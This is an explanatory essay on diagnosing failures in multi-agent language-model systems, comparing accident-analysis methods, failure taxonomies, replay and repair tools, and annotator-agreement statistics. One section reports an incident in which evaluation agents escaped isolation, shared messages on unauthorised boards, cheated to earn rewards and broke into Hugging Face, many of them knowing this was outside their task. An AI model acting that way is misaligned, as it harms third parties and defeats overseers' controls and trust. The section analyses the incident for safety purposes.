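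Dekker and colleagues describe the investigation of a TWA airliner that exploded off New York. The investigators wanted a "eureka part", one broken component that would explain the loss of the aircraft, and never found it. They concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded, but couldn't be certain what ignited it. US regulators later required airlines to make such tanks less flammable, which was a sensible fix even though the vapour had been there on countless safe flights. The case supports resilience engineers, because there was no single broken part, but it also supports their critics, because investigators could recommend a specific remedy without a complete explanation.

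Critics worry that an emphasis on complexity makes such remedies harder to find. Ale and Slater, in *Complexity for complexity*, argue that advanced models of a system may be less useful to the people who have to make decisions. Cooper (2024), in *Rule-6 tames complexity*, objects to the idea that accidents emerge unpredictably from complex systems and that we can only manage the consequences. That objection isn't quite fair to Cook, who says people create safety continuously through their work. But Dekker and colleagues offer little help to a team that has one week to improve an agent and must choose what to work on. They advise investigators to gather as much information as possible, seek several accounts, consider the consequences of each recommendation, and be ready to revise their conclusions.

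Resilience engineers also argue that nobody can fully reconstruct the conditions behind an accident, because the system has changed by the time the investigation starts. This applies only weakly to agents, because a developer who can replay a saved run largely avoids the problem. An exact replay may be impossible, though, if a website has changed or a company has retired the model.

### Accidents as failures of control

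Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also sees safety as a property of the whole system, but gives investigators more definite things to look for. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) explains that Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, one that can't be reduced to the properties of the components. The system stays safe as long as its controls enforce certain constraints on its behavior, so an accident means that the controls failed to enforce them.

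The basic unit of this model is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives instructions to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It bases each instruction on its picture of the current situation. The loop can fail because the instruction is wrong, nobody carries it out, feedback is missing, or the controller's picture is out of date. Leveson calls the model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and the method for applying it to accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory).

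In the failed phone login, the supervisor was the controller, and it wrongly assumed the username was an email address. The phone agent's vague report didn't correct that assumption, so the supervisor had no reason to change its instruction. An analyst could describe this without deciding which agent was to blame, and would probably recommend better feedback, such as a report that includes the required format.

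MAST handles the same failure differently. Even in its "inter-agent misalignment" category, most modes describe something one agent did or failed to do, and none describes a loop in which a wrong belief survives because the feedback is too vague.

With CAST, the analyst still has to choose which loops to draw and which constraints matter. They could draw a higher loop in which the developer controls both agents, and conclude that the developer should have tested them on apps with unusual login fields.

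### Whether systemic methods are more reliable

Methods like CAST would be a better basis for fixes if different analysts reached the same results with them. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports the most thorough test of this, covering CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet. With AcciMap, analysts place contributing factors at different levels of a system, from equipment up to government, and draw links between them. With AcciNet, they assign the factors to a network of tasks.

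Thirty people who worked in safety or related fields used each method to analyse the March 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They received training, practised on a ferry disaster, and had an hour per method. Four weeks later they repeated the whole exercise. To compare analysts with each other, the researchers used the second set of results from ten of the more experienced participants.

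The table's first two numeric columns show how often a second analysis matched a choice made in the first. The "overall" rows give a correlation that also accounts for the options both analyses left out. This correlation is 1 for identical analyses and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Task | Same person, four weeks apart | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Place factors at levels | 0.76 | 0.57 |
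| | Draw links between factors | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| | Overall | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | Assign factors to parts of the control structure | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | Classify the control or feedback failure | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| | Overall | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | Assign factors to tasks | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| | Classify the factors | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| | Overall | 0.48 | 0.34 |

All the overall scores are far below 0.8, the level the researchers regard as acceptable. They are roughly comparable to the kappas for agent taxonomies, because this correlation equals Cohen's kappa when two analysts use each answer at the same rate and is otherwise somewhat higher. CAST scored highest of the three systemic methods, at 0.49, which is still below the usual range in the larger studies of agent failures.

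The lowest figures in the table are for links between factors, and resilience engineers consider these interactions the most important part of an accident. When one analyst connected two factors, another made the same connection only 27% of the time, though this is much better than guessing because there were 666 possible pairs. Even the same analyst drew most of their links differently a month later. In an earlier health-care study described in the same paper, three teams each made an AcciMap of the same case and drew 15, 21 and 31 links.

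Participants would probably have agreed less if the researchers had not supplied the contributing factors and, for CAST, a finished diagram of the control structure. But most participants were new to the methods, and they worked quickly on a single crash. MAST's developers also agreed poorly in their first round, so more practice and clearer definitions might raise the scores for CAST.

Filho and colleagues' comparison of the ferry analyses also favoured Leveson's approach. The factors in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, against 38% for the two AcciMaps, though each figure comes from just one pair of analyses. Hulme, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose*, assessed accuracy by comparing participants' results with an expert analysis and concluded that none of the three methods produced satisfactory results.

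Dekker and colleagues regard different accounts of an accident as a source of resilience and advise investigators to collect them. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues against this, because combining several unreliable analyses will turn up more false factors as well as more real ones, and a safety manager may spend money on both.

For agents, whether disagreement between analysts is a problem depends on how the developer uses their findings. If three analysts suggest five possible causes of a failed run, a developer who can test each one by changing something and rerunning the system benefits from having more ideas to test. But if the developer simply counts the analysts' labels and works on the most common one, disagreement makes the ranking unreliable. Nobody seems to have measured how well analysts agree when they apply CAST or AcciMap to traces from language-model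 agents, so there is no evidence yet that switching to these methods would make the counts more reliable.

### Two agents and a calendar

Ma and colleagues give the calendar attempt in the NASA search as an example of shared blame. The orchestrator asked for a year that the calendar didn't offer, and the browsing agent clicked on something else without reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues conclude that blaming either agent alone would be inappropriate.

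This looks like the kind of interaction resilience engineers describe. The orchestrator's mistake would have been easy to correct if the browsing agent had reported it, and the browsing agent would not have had to improvise if the instruction had been valid. Each mistake was probably necessary for this attempt to fail as it did. Correcting one might not have made the run succeed, since the system's other attempts failed for other reasons.

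But one fix may address both causes. In Leveson's terms, the orchestrator had a wrong picture of the page and received no feedback to correct it. Requiring the browsing agent to report any instruction it can't carry out would address this and also help with other pages and other mistaken instructions. This fix resembles the one for the phone login, although the two runs could get quite different labels under MAST.

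Ma and colleagues' own debugging tool would instead edit the orchestrator's plans and instructions, because improving the browsing agent usually means changing more of the system. The tool might direct the orchestrator to use a control that does exist. That could make the run succeed, but the browsing agent would remain just as likely to hide the next impossible instruction. A tool that can edit only one agent's messages will tend to find fixes in those messages, much as investigators find the causes their manual directs them to look for.

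The case doesn't show how common such interactions are. Ma and colleagues found shared blame between agents in 5 of the 29 runs (17%, 95% confidence interval about 8% to 35%). If that is typical, most failures in systems like this one don't involve two agents making each other's mistakes worse, and a label that names one agent may often be good enough.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger interaction happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other and from the internet broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared software service and about 700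 had joined the attack.

Under the usual rule for failure attribution, an annotator would look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the break-in. One candidate is the first message on the board where most of the agents communicated. But another agent had started a less popular board about five hours earlier, so the agents would probably have found each other without that message.

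OpenAI had accidentally removed an earlier board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. In early July, their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the messages. Agents had a new board by 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline records the rebuild as complete. The accidental removal is about as close as a real incident comes to a rerun with one step removed, and the agents repeated that step.

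Several of the conditions behind the incident look ordinary on their own. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents working separately could all use the same software service. The published description of the test required correct answers to come from the intended method, but OpenAI's version didn't check this. Many agents had already got correct answers by cheating, but they had read the description and believed those answers wouldn't count, so they kept looking for a way around a check that didn't exist.

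The impossible tasks also pass Reason's test, because they distinguish the agents that joined in from those that didn't. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The missing safeguards fail Reason's test, since they were missing from every run. Yet OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software controls it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the evaluation. The factor that explains which agents misbehaved may therefore not be the one that would have stopped most of them.

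Other parts of the story don't look like normal work that combined badly, and calling them all ordinary adaptation would excuse too much. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while a few refused. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was.

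The published accounts differ in how far they attribute the incident to a single cause. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives one in its headline but also covers gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI lists four patterns of behaviour (cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting other agents' goals), along with missing safeguards and a slow response to warnings. But it also describes several different factors as central. It says one unreleased model primarily drove the incident, calls cheating "a primary driver" and the agents' refusal to give up "another key driver", and places the message boards "at the heart" of what happened. These statements can all be true only if none of them identifies the root cause.

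Wijk and colleagues do not name a root cause. They describe how the agents reasoned and worked together, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. They also disagree with OpenAI's emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, and think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. This affects which fix would work, because hiding the solutions more carefully would do little about agents that already had the answers and were worried about the scoring.

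OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitors for catching this kind of behaviour, so it is not a fair test of how they would handle a new incident. An alert also has to reach someone who understands it, which didn't happen in May.

METR still wants to find root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has proposed that outside researchers try to trace agents' serious misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. This fits much of the resilience engineers' argument, since training could be one of several causes and still be the one the developer is best placed to change. METR also suggests removing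 parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. If agents trained without those parts stopped forming message boards, OpenAI would know that changing the data could help, whether or not anyone called the data the root cause.

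## Whether acting on a label repairs the failure

A developer can test whether a label points to something worth changing by making the change and rerunning the system. Cemri and colleagues did this with MAST on ChatDev and AG2. Both systems improved, but it is much harder to show that using the labels caused the improvement.

### MAST's changes to ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. They first changed the agents' prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, and the reviewing agents had to look for unusual cases specific to the task. Second, they changed ChatDev from going through its stages once to sending a program back for revision until the chief technology officer confirms that it satisfies the reviews, up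 to a maximum number of rounds.

Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to a system built with AG2, a toolkit for multi-agent systems, on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM-Plus. The first change gave the prompts a clearer structure and a section on checking the answer. The second divided the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

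The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved. HumanEval is a standard set of short programming problems.

| Version | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 89.6 | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| New prompts | 34.4 | 90.3 | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| New structure | 40.6 | 91.5 | 85.50 | 88.83 |

The largest gains, 9.4 and 15.6 points, are three and five extra programs out of 32. Suppose the new structure fixed five programs and broke none. If it had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all five would still go the same way one time in 16. Reliably detecting a difference between 25% and 40.6% would take about 140 programs per version.

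The AG2 results are stronger evidence because they average repeated runs on 200 problems. The new prompts added about five points with either model. The new structure added 4.6 points with GPT-4o but only 0.75 with GPT-4, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.4). The benefit of even a sensible change can therefore depend on which model the system uses.

Cemri and colleagues also ran their automated annotator on the new traces and found fewer failures overall. This is encouraging, but it partly repeats the first result. The annotator is unlikely to mark "incorrect verification" on a run that ends with a correct program, so any change that raises the success rate will tend to lower the count for that mode. Comparing only the failed runs before and after the change would be more informative.

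The experiment also doesn't show whether the fixes came from the taxonomy or from general good sense. Clearer roles and a final check are among the first things an experienced developer might try, and Cemri and colleagues had already spent many hours reading traces. A fair test would give one team the label counts and another team only the traces, allow both the same time, and compare their fixes. Nobody seems to have done this. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that their changes solved the problem, and they conclude in their published abstract that the failures "require more sophisticated solutions".

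### When a rerun succeeds by luck

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a success after a change may have nothing to do with the change. Luan and colleagues measured this in AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, the three systems they used for SymFail. They took 54 successful runs and repeated each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed repeat. This happened even though they had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero.

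Failures are unstable too. When Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks from the start, the same failure came back only 68% of the time, according to a language model that compared the runs. A developer who made a useless change and then checked whether the original failure had gone would therefore find it gone in nearly a third of reruns. (A manual check suggests that the model's mistakes explain only a few points of this.)

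A rerun can pass because the system guessed correctly. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The first run failed because the pages the system retrieved didn't contain the weather observations. In one rerun, the system didn't find them either, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted this. In two other reruns, the system had to reconsider its earlier answer and reported that it couldn't determine the rate. That was a better response to the missing evidence, but it counted as a failure.

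### Replaying a run up to one step

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to remove some of this luck by holding the early part of a run fixed. SymTrace records each request a system makes to a model or tool, together with the reply. To replay the run, it restarts the system and answers each request with the recorded reply, stopping if a request doesn't match the record. At a chosen step, it adds advice to the request and sends it to the live model, and the run continues from there without recorded replies.

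In the phone login, for example, SymTrace could reproduce the supervisor's wrong instruction and the documentation that the phone agent retrieved. It could then advise the phone agent just before the first login attempt. If the login succeeded, it couldn't be because the supervisor happened to give a better instruction.

Luck can still affect the later steps. Without any advice, replay reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, 13 points more often than a full rerun. The advantage was 26 points when SymTrace could reuse at least nine recorded events, but in most failures it reused only two or three, so replay was close to starting again. Replay also doesn't restore changes outside the system. If the first run created a database entry, replay returns the old "success" message without creating the entry again.

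Luan and colleagues then tried to repair all 536 failures in SymFail. Some methods restarted the whole task up to three times, while others replayed the run and gave advice at one step.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired | Recorded API calls per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 3 | 37 (6.9%) | 1.9 |
| Rerun with a request to reflect on the first answer | 3 | 23 (4.3%) | 1.7 |
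| Rerun with general criticism of the first answer | 3 | 20 (3.7%) | 1.6 |
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) | 1.3 |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) | 1.5 |
| Advice about symptoms at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 (20.1%) | 2.5 |

The symptom-based method had the highest repair rate on all three systems, ranging from 16% on AG2 to 25% on CrewAI. It had only one attempt per failure, so extra attempts don't explain its lead.

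However, the plain reruns may not have been a fair comparison. Only about two API calls were recorded for every three attempts, although each attempt needs at least one call to a model. Either the records are incomplete or many attempts crashed early, and Luan and colleagues count crashes as failed repairs. The prompt for these reruns also asked for only a final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which could encourage an agent to answer without looking anything up.

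The 54 repeated successes give a rough idea of what ordinary reruns should achieve. Originally, 64 of the 600 runs succeeded. If 52% of repeat attempts fail, about 34 of those 64 would fail the next time. If the system has not changed, its overall success rate should stay about the same, so about 34 of the 536 failures, or 6%, should succeed in a single attempt. The same reasoning gives 12% to 16% within three attempts, around twice what the plain reruns achieved.

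This reduces the advantage of the symptom-based method but doesn't remove it. One guided attempt repaired 20% of the failures, against an expected 6% for one ordinary rerun. Some of the 20% is probably still luck, because the benchmark would accept a good guess after guided advice, as it did in the Chicago case. The guided attempts also repaired only 14 of the 37 failures that ordinary reruns had repaired.

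### What the guided method shows about labels

The method uses fixed rules to check each completed step for symptoms such as a repeated action, an unresolved tool error or an answer given without a tool it needed. The rules assign one or more of SymFail's four categories, which a language model can reject but not add to. The method then scores the step using the model's confidence and other evidence, such as how late the step comes in the run. The first step to score at least 0.5 triggers a replay, and the agent receives advice listing the symptoms and evidence, with a request to revise the step.

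With the random-step method, the agent instead received an instruction to check the task requirements and correct any problem. The two methods therefore differed in the choice of step, the evidence provided and whether the advice included a category. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the choice of step and the advice together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

The category label may have contributed very little. If a web page returned an error and the agent ignored it, pointing out the error might be enough, whether it was labeled an "unresolved runtime condition" or a "plan-action-outcome inconsistency". Someone could test this by intervening at the same steps with the same evidence, but leaving out the category or giving the wrong one. If the repair rate stayed at 20%, the taxonomy would have helped only in locating the step.

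The labels in the advice came from rules and a model, so agreement among SymFail's human annotators (a kappa of 0.62 for the primary category) also doesn't directly bear on this result. A useful follow-up would compare repair rates when those labels matched the final human labels with rates when they didn't. A large difference would show that correct labels matter.

Luan and colleagues call their categories symptoms, and they conclude that a symptom can guide a repair without identifying a unique root cause. This is plausible, because advice to try something else may help an agent that keeps repeating a failed search, even if nobody knows why it got stuck.

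The symptom score is much less useful for predicting which repairs will work. The method repaired 24% of the 78 failures with a step that scored at least 0.95, hardly more than the 20% it repaired of all 536. The threshold of 0.5 excluded none of the failures, and the repair experiment didn't include successful runs. If the method also finds suspicious steps in those, it will interrupt runs that would have succeeded, and some might then fail, since tasks that succeed once often fail when repeated.

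### Testing a diagnosis by editing the run

SymTrace's advice still leaves the agent to work out a better action. DoVer, the debugging tool that Ma and colleagues built after their review of Who&When, proposes a specific change and tests it. A language model divides a failed run into separate attempts, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each attempt, the model names a faulty agent and step, gives a reason, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions. DoVer then restores the system to the point just before the original message, substitutes the new version and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each diagnosis.

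Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents usually follow the new instruction but make little or no progress. If the agents don't follow it, the test is usually inconclusive. The other diagnoses in the table are partly confirmed, meaning the agents made measurable progress but usually failed.

| Tasks | Solved before any edit | Diagnoses tested | Edited runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
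|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 2 of 28 | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 3 of 29 | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 19 of 45 | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| GSM-Plus | 2,186 of 2,400 | 198 | 49.0% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Ma and colleagues summarise these results as recovering 18% to 28% of failures on the web tasks and 49% on the mathematics problems, but these are percentages of edited runs, not of failed tasks. A task with four attempts gets four diagnoses and twelve edited runs, so the share of tasks with at least one success could be much higher. On the other hand, DoVer produced no edit for 73 of the 214 failures on GSM-Plus, in some cases because the model wrongly classified the run as free of mistakes.

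The repair rate is higher on tasks the system was already better at solving. Real repairs would probably produce this pattern, since agents are more likely to finish an easy task once someone has corrected them. Reruns that succeeded by chance would produce it too, and Ma and colleagues didn't include plain reruns for comparison. The 49% repair rate on GSM-Plus is especially hard to interpret because the system solves 91% of those problems without help.

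Ma and colleagues' reruns of the Who&When tasks provide an unplanned baseline. Who&When contains only failed runs, and its logs don't hold enough information to replay them, so the tasks were run again from the start. Five of the 57 succeeded without edits (9%, 95% confidence interval about 4% to 19%). The edited runs succeeded about twice as often, even though they came only from tasks that had now failed twice, which suggests that the edits helped. But the model that wrote the edits had seen the correct answers. Although its prompt told it not to reveal them, knowing them could still help it choose a good direction. Luan and colleagues withheld the answers from their method.

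Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which the system criticises and revises its work at the end of a run. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. This is some evidence for intervening earlier, but DoVer also had many more chances to succeed, with an average of about twelve edited runs per task.

Two successes in three runs are weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. If a run would succeed 20% of the time without a useful edit, about 10% of wrong diagnoses would pass this test by luck. If it would succeed 40% of the time, about 35% would pass, the same share that Ma and colleagues confirmed on the easiest GAIA tasks. The real success rate for tasks that have just failed is probably well below 40%, but we don't know it without reruns that leave out the edit.

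Refuting a diagnosis can be more convincing. In one run, the system had to find the arrival time of a Florida commuter train. DoVer attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file and instructed it to open the file. But the agent had already opened that file, and opening it again made no difference. In other cases, an edit may fail because the model diagnosed the right problem but wrote a poor correction.

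### When different repairs save the same run

Ma and colleagues found that several interventions could each repair the same failed run. This is a problem for any method designed to identify a single decisive step.

Suppose a system makes three separate attempts to find a document. It searches the wrong archive in the first, uses the wrong date in the second, and misreads a file name in the third. Any one successful attempt would have been enough, so correcting any one of the three mistakes repairs the run. All three meet the usual definition of a decisive error, so the run has no single cause.

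An edit can correct a run even when the step it changes didn't cause the failure. In the museum run, telling the agent at step 1 to look on the museum's own website might lead to the right answer, although the misspelled search at that step did no harm.

DoVer successfully repaired a failed search for a NASA picture. It diagnosed the problem as the browsing agent scrolling aimlessly through the archive, and changed the agent's instructions to search by date and keyword instead. The system then found the right picture and eventually the right answer. This shows that the new strategy works, but it doesn't settle whether the original problem was the agent's scrolling, the instruction to scroll, or the later attempt with the calendar, which might also have succeeded with a better instruction.

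A successful edit therefore shows what would have helped, which is different from the cause that a failure label is supposed to identify. Knowing what would have helped is often enough for developers, but the edit shows this for only one run.

### From a repaired run to a fixed system

The edit to the NASA search is a repair, not a fix, because it names a particular archive and particular dates. After reading the inconclusive GAIA cases, Ma and colleagues also made two lasting changes to the browsing agent. They added a command for jumping to the bottom of a page, because the agent had scrolled down one screen and stopped when DoVer told it to go there. They also improved its handling of PDFs, which it couldn't read properly. DoVer could then repair three more cases. These changes look like fixes, since any task might involve a long page or a PDF. But the three cases were among those that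 had revealed the problems, and they still needed DoVer's edits to succeed.

In the MAST experiments, HumanEval comes closest to testing the changes on different tasks. ChatDev gained only 0.7 and 1.9 points there, though it had little room to improve. The result gives no sign that the changes did harm, but it is weak evidence that they carry over to new tasks.

IBM's work with MAST could have provided a better test. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used MAST to label 310 runs from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose outages and do other IT operations work. They recommend requiring outside evidence before an agent can declare success. They also recommend strict stopping rules for Kimi-K2, and cleaner records of earlier steps and earlier detection of errors for GPT-OSS-120B. The advice is specific and mostly sensible,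 but they report no experiment on ITBench that tests any of it.

Instead, they cite gains from earlier work on other systems. They say prompt engineering and similar manual changes brought improvements of at most about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as adding a summarising agent or tightening the stopping rules, brought up to 53%. However, in the MAST paper, the 15.6-point gain came from changing ChatDev's structure, while changing its prompts gained 9.4 points. On AG2, the new prompts did at least as well as the new structure. These results therefore don't support a general rule that structural changes work better.

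The labels can also lead to conflicting advice about what to fix. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure and describe it as fatal, but later list it as recoverable. They also describe reasoning-action mismatch as both fatal and recoverable. They report that Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less often in failed runs than in successful ones, and suggest that it sometimes fails because it doesn't try enough times. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found the opposite with the same model. Depending on which paper they read, a developer might limit repeated actions or encourage the agent to keep trying.

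A ranking of past failures is also of limited use for predicting how a new design will fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't use MAST and a description of a system to predict which of the 14 failure modes the system will show most often. The same problem arises after a structural fix, because the changed system may fail in new ways.

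*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns that developers could use its taxonomy to add superficial monitoring that makes an unreliable system seem trustworthy. For example, adding a verifier that approves most wrong answers will reduce the number of labels for missing verification, but users will receive almost as many wrong answers as before. Developers should therefore judge a fix by how many tasks the system completes correctly, and use label counts only to help explain the result.

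The best fix may be one that no label suggests. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or outperformed a multi-agent system at much lower cost. A developer who counted communication failures between agents might spend weeks improving the agents' messages without checking whether the task needed several agents.

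## How much agreement a decision to fix requires

Whether imperfect labels are good enough depends on what developers plan to do with them, but the usual kappa thresholds are the same for every use. Labels that are good enough to check whether a fix worked can be too poor for choosing the fix.

Suppose an agent system produces 100 failures, each with one correct type:

- 40 are type A, information withholding.
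- 35 are type B, failure to ask for clarification.
- 25 are type C, premature termination.

The annotator always recognises type C, but labels 30% of the A failures as B and 10% of the B failures as A, because withholding and failing to ask can occur in the same exchange, as they did in the failed phone login. On average, the counts become 31.5 for A, 43.5 for B and 25 for C, so B ranks first even though A is more common.

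This annotator's kappa with the correct labels is about 0.76. A real team wouldn't have the correct labels, so it would compare two annotators. If both made these mistakes independently, their kappa with each other would be 0.64, which is typical of the larger studies of agent failures. Both would tend to rank B first.

### Four uses for the same labels

A developer may only want to explain one incident. A failure labelled B is truly B 72% of the time, so more than a quarter of these explanations are wrong. The experts who worked for In and colleagues spent about 31 minutes each on a long run. If a second reading of the trace took that long and always found the right type, it would save time on average whenever acting on a wrong B label would waste more than about two hours. For A labels, which are right 89% of the time, the threshold is more than four and a half hours.

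*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives similar advice without the arithmetic. Jarmak separates deciding what to look at next (triage) from reaching a verdict on the cause. Jarmak accepts automated labels for triage, but says a named person should sign any verdict that changes what the team repairs or who is held responsible.

Teams can also use labels to rank failure types and decide which to fix first. Suppose 40 of 100 failures are type A, 35 are type B, and a fix removes 60% of the failures of its type. Fixing A would remove 24 failures and fixing B would remove 21, so a team that wrongly ranked B first would remove 3 fewer failures. Better labels might not prevent this mistake. If the team draws 100 failures at random from a larger set with this mix, even a perfect annotator would find more B than A about a quarter of the time.

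A constant bias matters less when a team compares two systems. Suppose a second system, given the same tasks, has 30 A failures, 45 B and 25 C. The same annotator would report 25.5 A failures for it, correctly finding fewer than for the first system but putting the difference at 6 instead of 10.

The comparison fails if the annotator makes different mistakes on each system. Suppose the second system fails exactly as the first does, but its traces record what information each agent had, so the annotator labels every run correctly. The second system then appears to have 8.5 more A failures than the first, only because its traces are better. Jarmak warns that changing the instrumentation between the arms of an experiment changes the measuring apparatus.

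Checking whether a fix worked depends least on the labels. The fix for A cuts the true number of A failures from 40 to 16, a 60% drop. The number labeled A falls by only 53%, and the number labeled B falls from 43.5 to 36.3 even though the fix did nothing for B. A team might wrongly conclude that the fix had helped with both. But the total falls from 100 to 76 however the failures are labeled, so the team can see that the fix worked without using the labels. The team needs the labels only to find out what kinds of failure remain, or whether the fix has introduced a new kind.

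Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability (one annotator gives the same answers again), replicability (independent annotators give the same answers) and accuracy (the answers match a trusted standard). Comparing systems and checking fixes depend mainly on stability, while explaining an incident depends on accuracy. A ranking also needs accuracy, but only in the totals, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If the annotator had also labelled 12 of the B failures as A, the counts would have been exactly right despite the extra mistakes.

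### When a wrong ranking is expensive

With these error rates, the annotator will rank B above A whenever B is more than half as common as A. The table varies the mix of failures while keeping the error rates the same.

| True A, B, C | Labelled A, B, C | Kappa with correct labels | Ranked first | Cost per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 31.5, 43.5, 25 | 0.76 | B | 3 |
| 49, 26, 25 | 36.9, 38.1, 25 | 0.74 | B | About 14 |
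| 60, 15, 25 | 43.5, 31.5, 25 | 0.69 | A | 0 |

The only correct ranking came from the case with the lowest kappa, and two cases with nearly identical kappas had very different consequences. No kappa cut-off would separate the good decision from the bad ones.

How well each fix works can matter more than the failure counts. If the fix for A removes only 30% of A failures, it prevents 12, so B was the better choice and the annotator's mistake did no harm. If the fix for B removes only 10% of B failures, choosing B leaves about 20 more failures in 100 than choosing A would, instead of 3 more. A team that has mediocre labels but knows roughly how well each fix works may therefore choose better than one that has excellent labels but assumes all fixes are equally good.

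Some failures also do more harm than others. If one A failure does as much damage as ten B failures, fixing A prevents the equivalent of 240 B failures, while fixing B prevents 21. Jarmak likewise argues that a frequent error the system recovers from may deserve less attention than a rare one that invalidates an evaluation.

How much the extra failures matter also depends on how many runs the agent handles and how long the failures continue. If the 100 failures came from 1,000 runs, the 3 extra failures are trivial for a small internal tool, but a service with a million runs a month would have 3,000 extra each month. If the team plans to make both fixes, the extra failures continue only until it finishes the second one.

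### Systematic and random errors

The annotator in the example mislabels 15.5 of every 100 failures, and 12 of those are type A failures labelled B. Suppose another annotator makes the same number of mistakes but mislabels 15.5% of each type, choosing each of the two wrong labels equally often.

| | A | B | C | Kappa with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 40 | 35 | 25 | 1 |
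| Mistakes mostly from A to B | 31.5 | 43.5 | 25 | 0.76 |
| Mistakes spread evenly | 38.5 | 34.6 | 26.9 | 0.76 |

Both annotators have the same kappa, but only the second gets the ranking right. Evenly spread mistakes bring the counts closer together without changing their order, unless about two thirds of the labels are wrong. Labelling more runs also helps the second annotator, because chance variation shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 failures, the first would rank B above A even more consistently. Random mistakes are no better for explaining single incidents, since both annotators are wrong 15.5% of the time and the second also gets some C failures wrong.

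Simulations by Reidsma and Carletta showed the same contrast. An overused label inflated a classifier's test scores only when kappa was below about 0.55 if the features strongly predicted the correct label, but it could inflate them even when kappa was above 0.8 if the features predicted it weakly.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest examining only the cases on which two annotators disagree, to see whether the labels follow a pattern. Artstein also recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns as well as to accept or reject a scheme, and *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* proposes separate measures of systematic and random disagreement. These methods can miss a bias that annotators share. Two annotators with the first annotator's habits would disagree on about 23 failures in 100, always over A and B. Those disagreements would show that A and B are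 hard to tell apart, but not that both annotators choose B too often, because each would choose B in half of them.

Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, argue that researchers cannot ignore the remaining errors unless agreement is near perfect. By their formula, if two annotators agree on 77% of cases, as these two would, their average accuracy can be at most 88.5%.

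Grimmer and colleagues recommend correcting the counts, much as Rogan and Gladen's formula does for a single failure mode. With several types, the correction uses the rate at which the annotator confuses each pair. Here the equations are:

0.7a + 0.1b = 31.5

0.3a + 0.9b = 43.5

The solution is a = 40 and b = 35, which restores the correct ranking.

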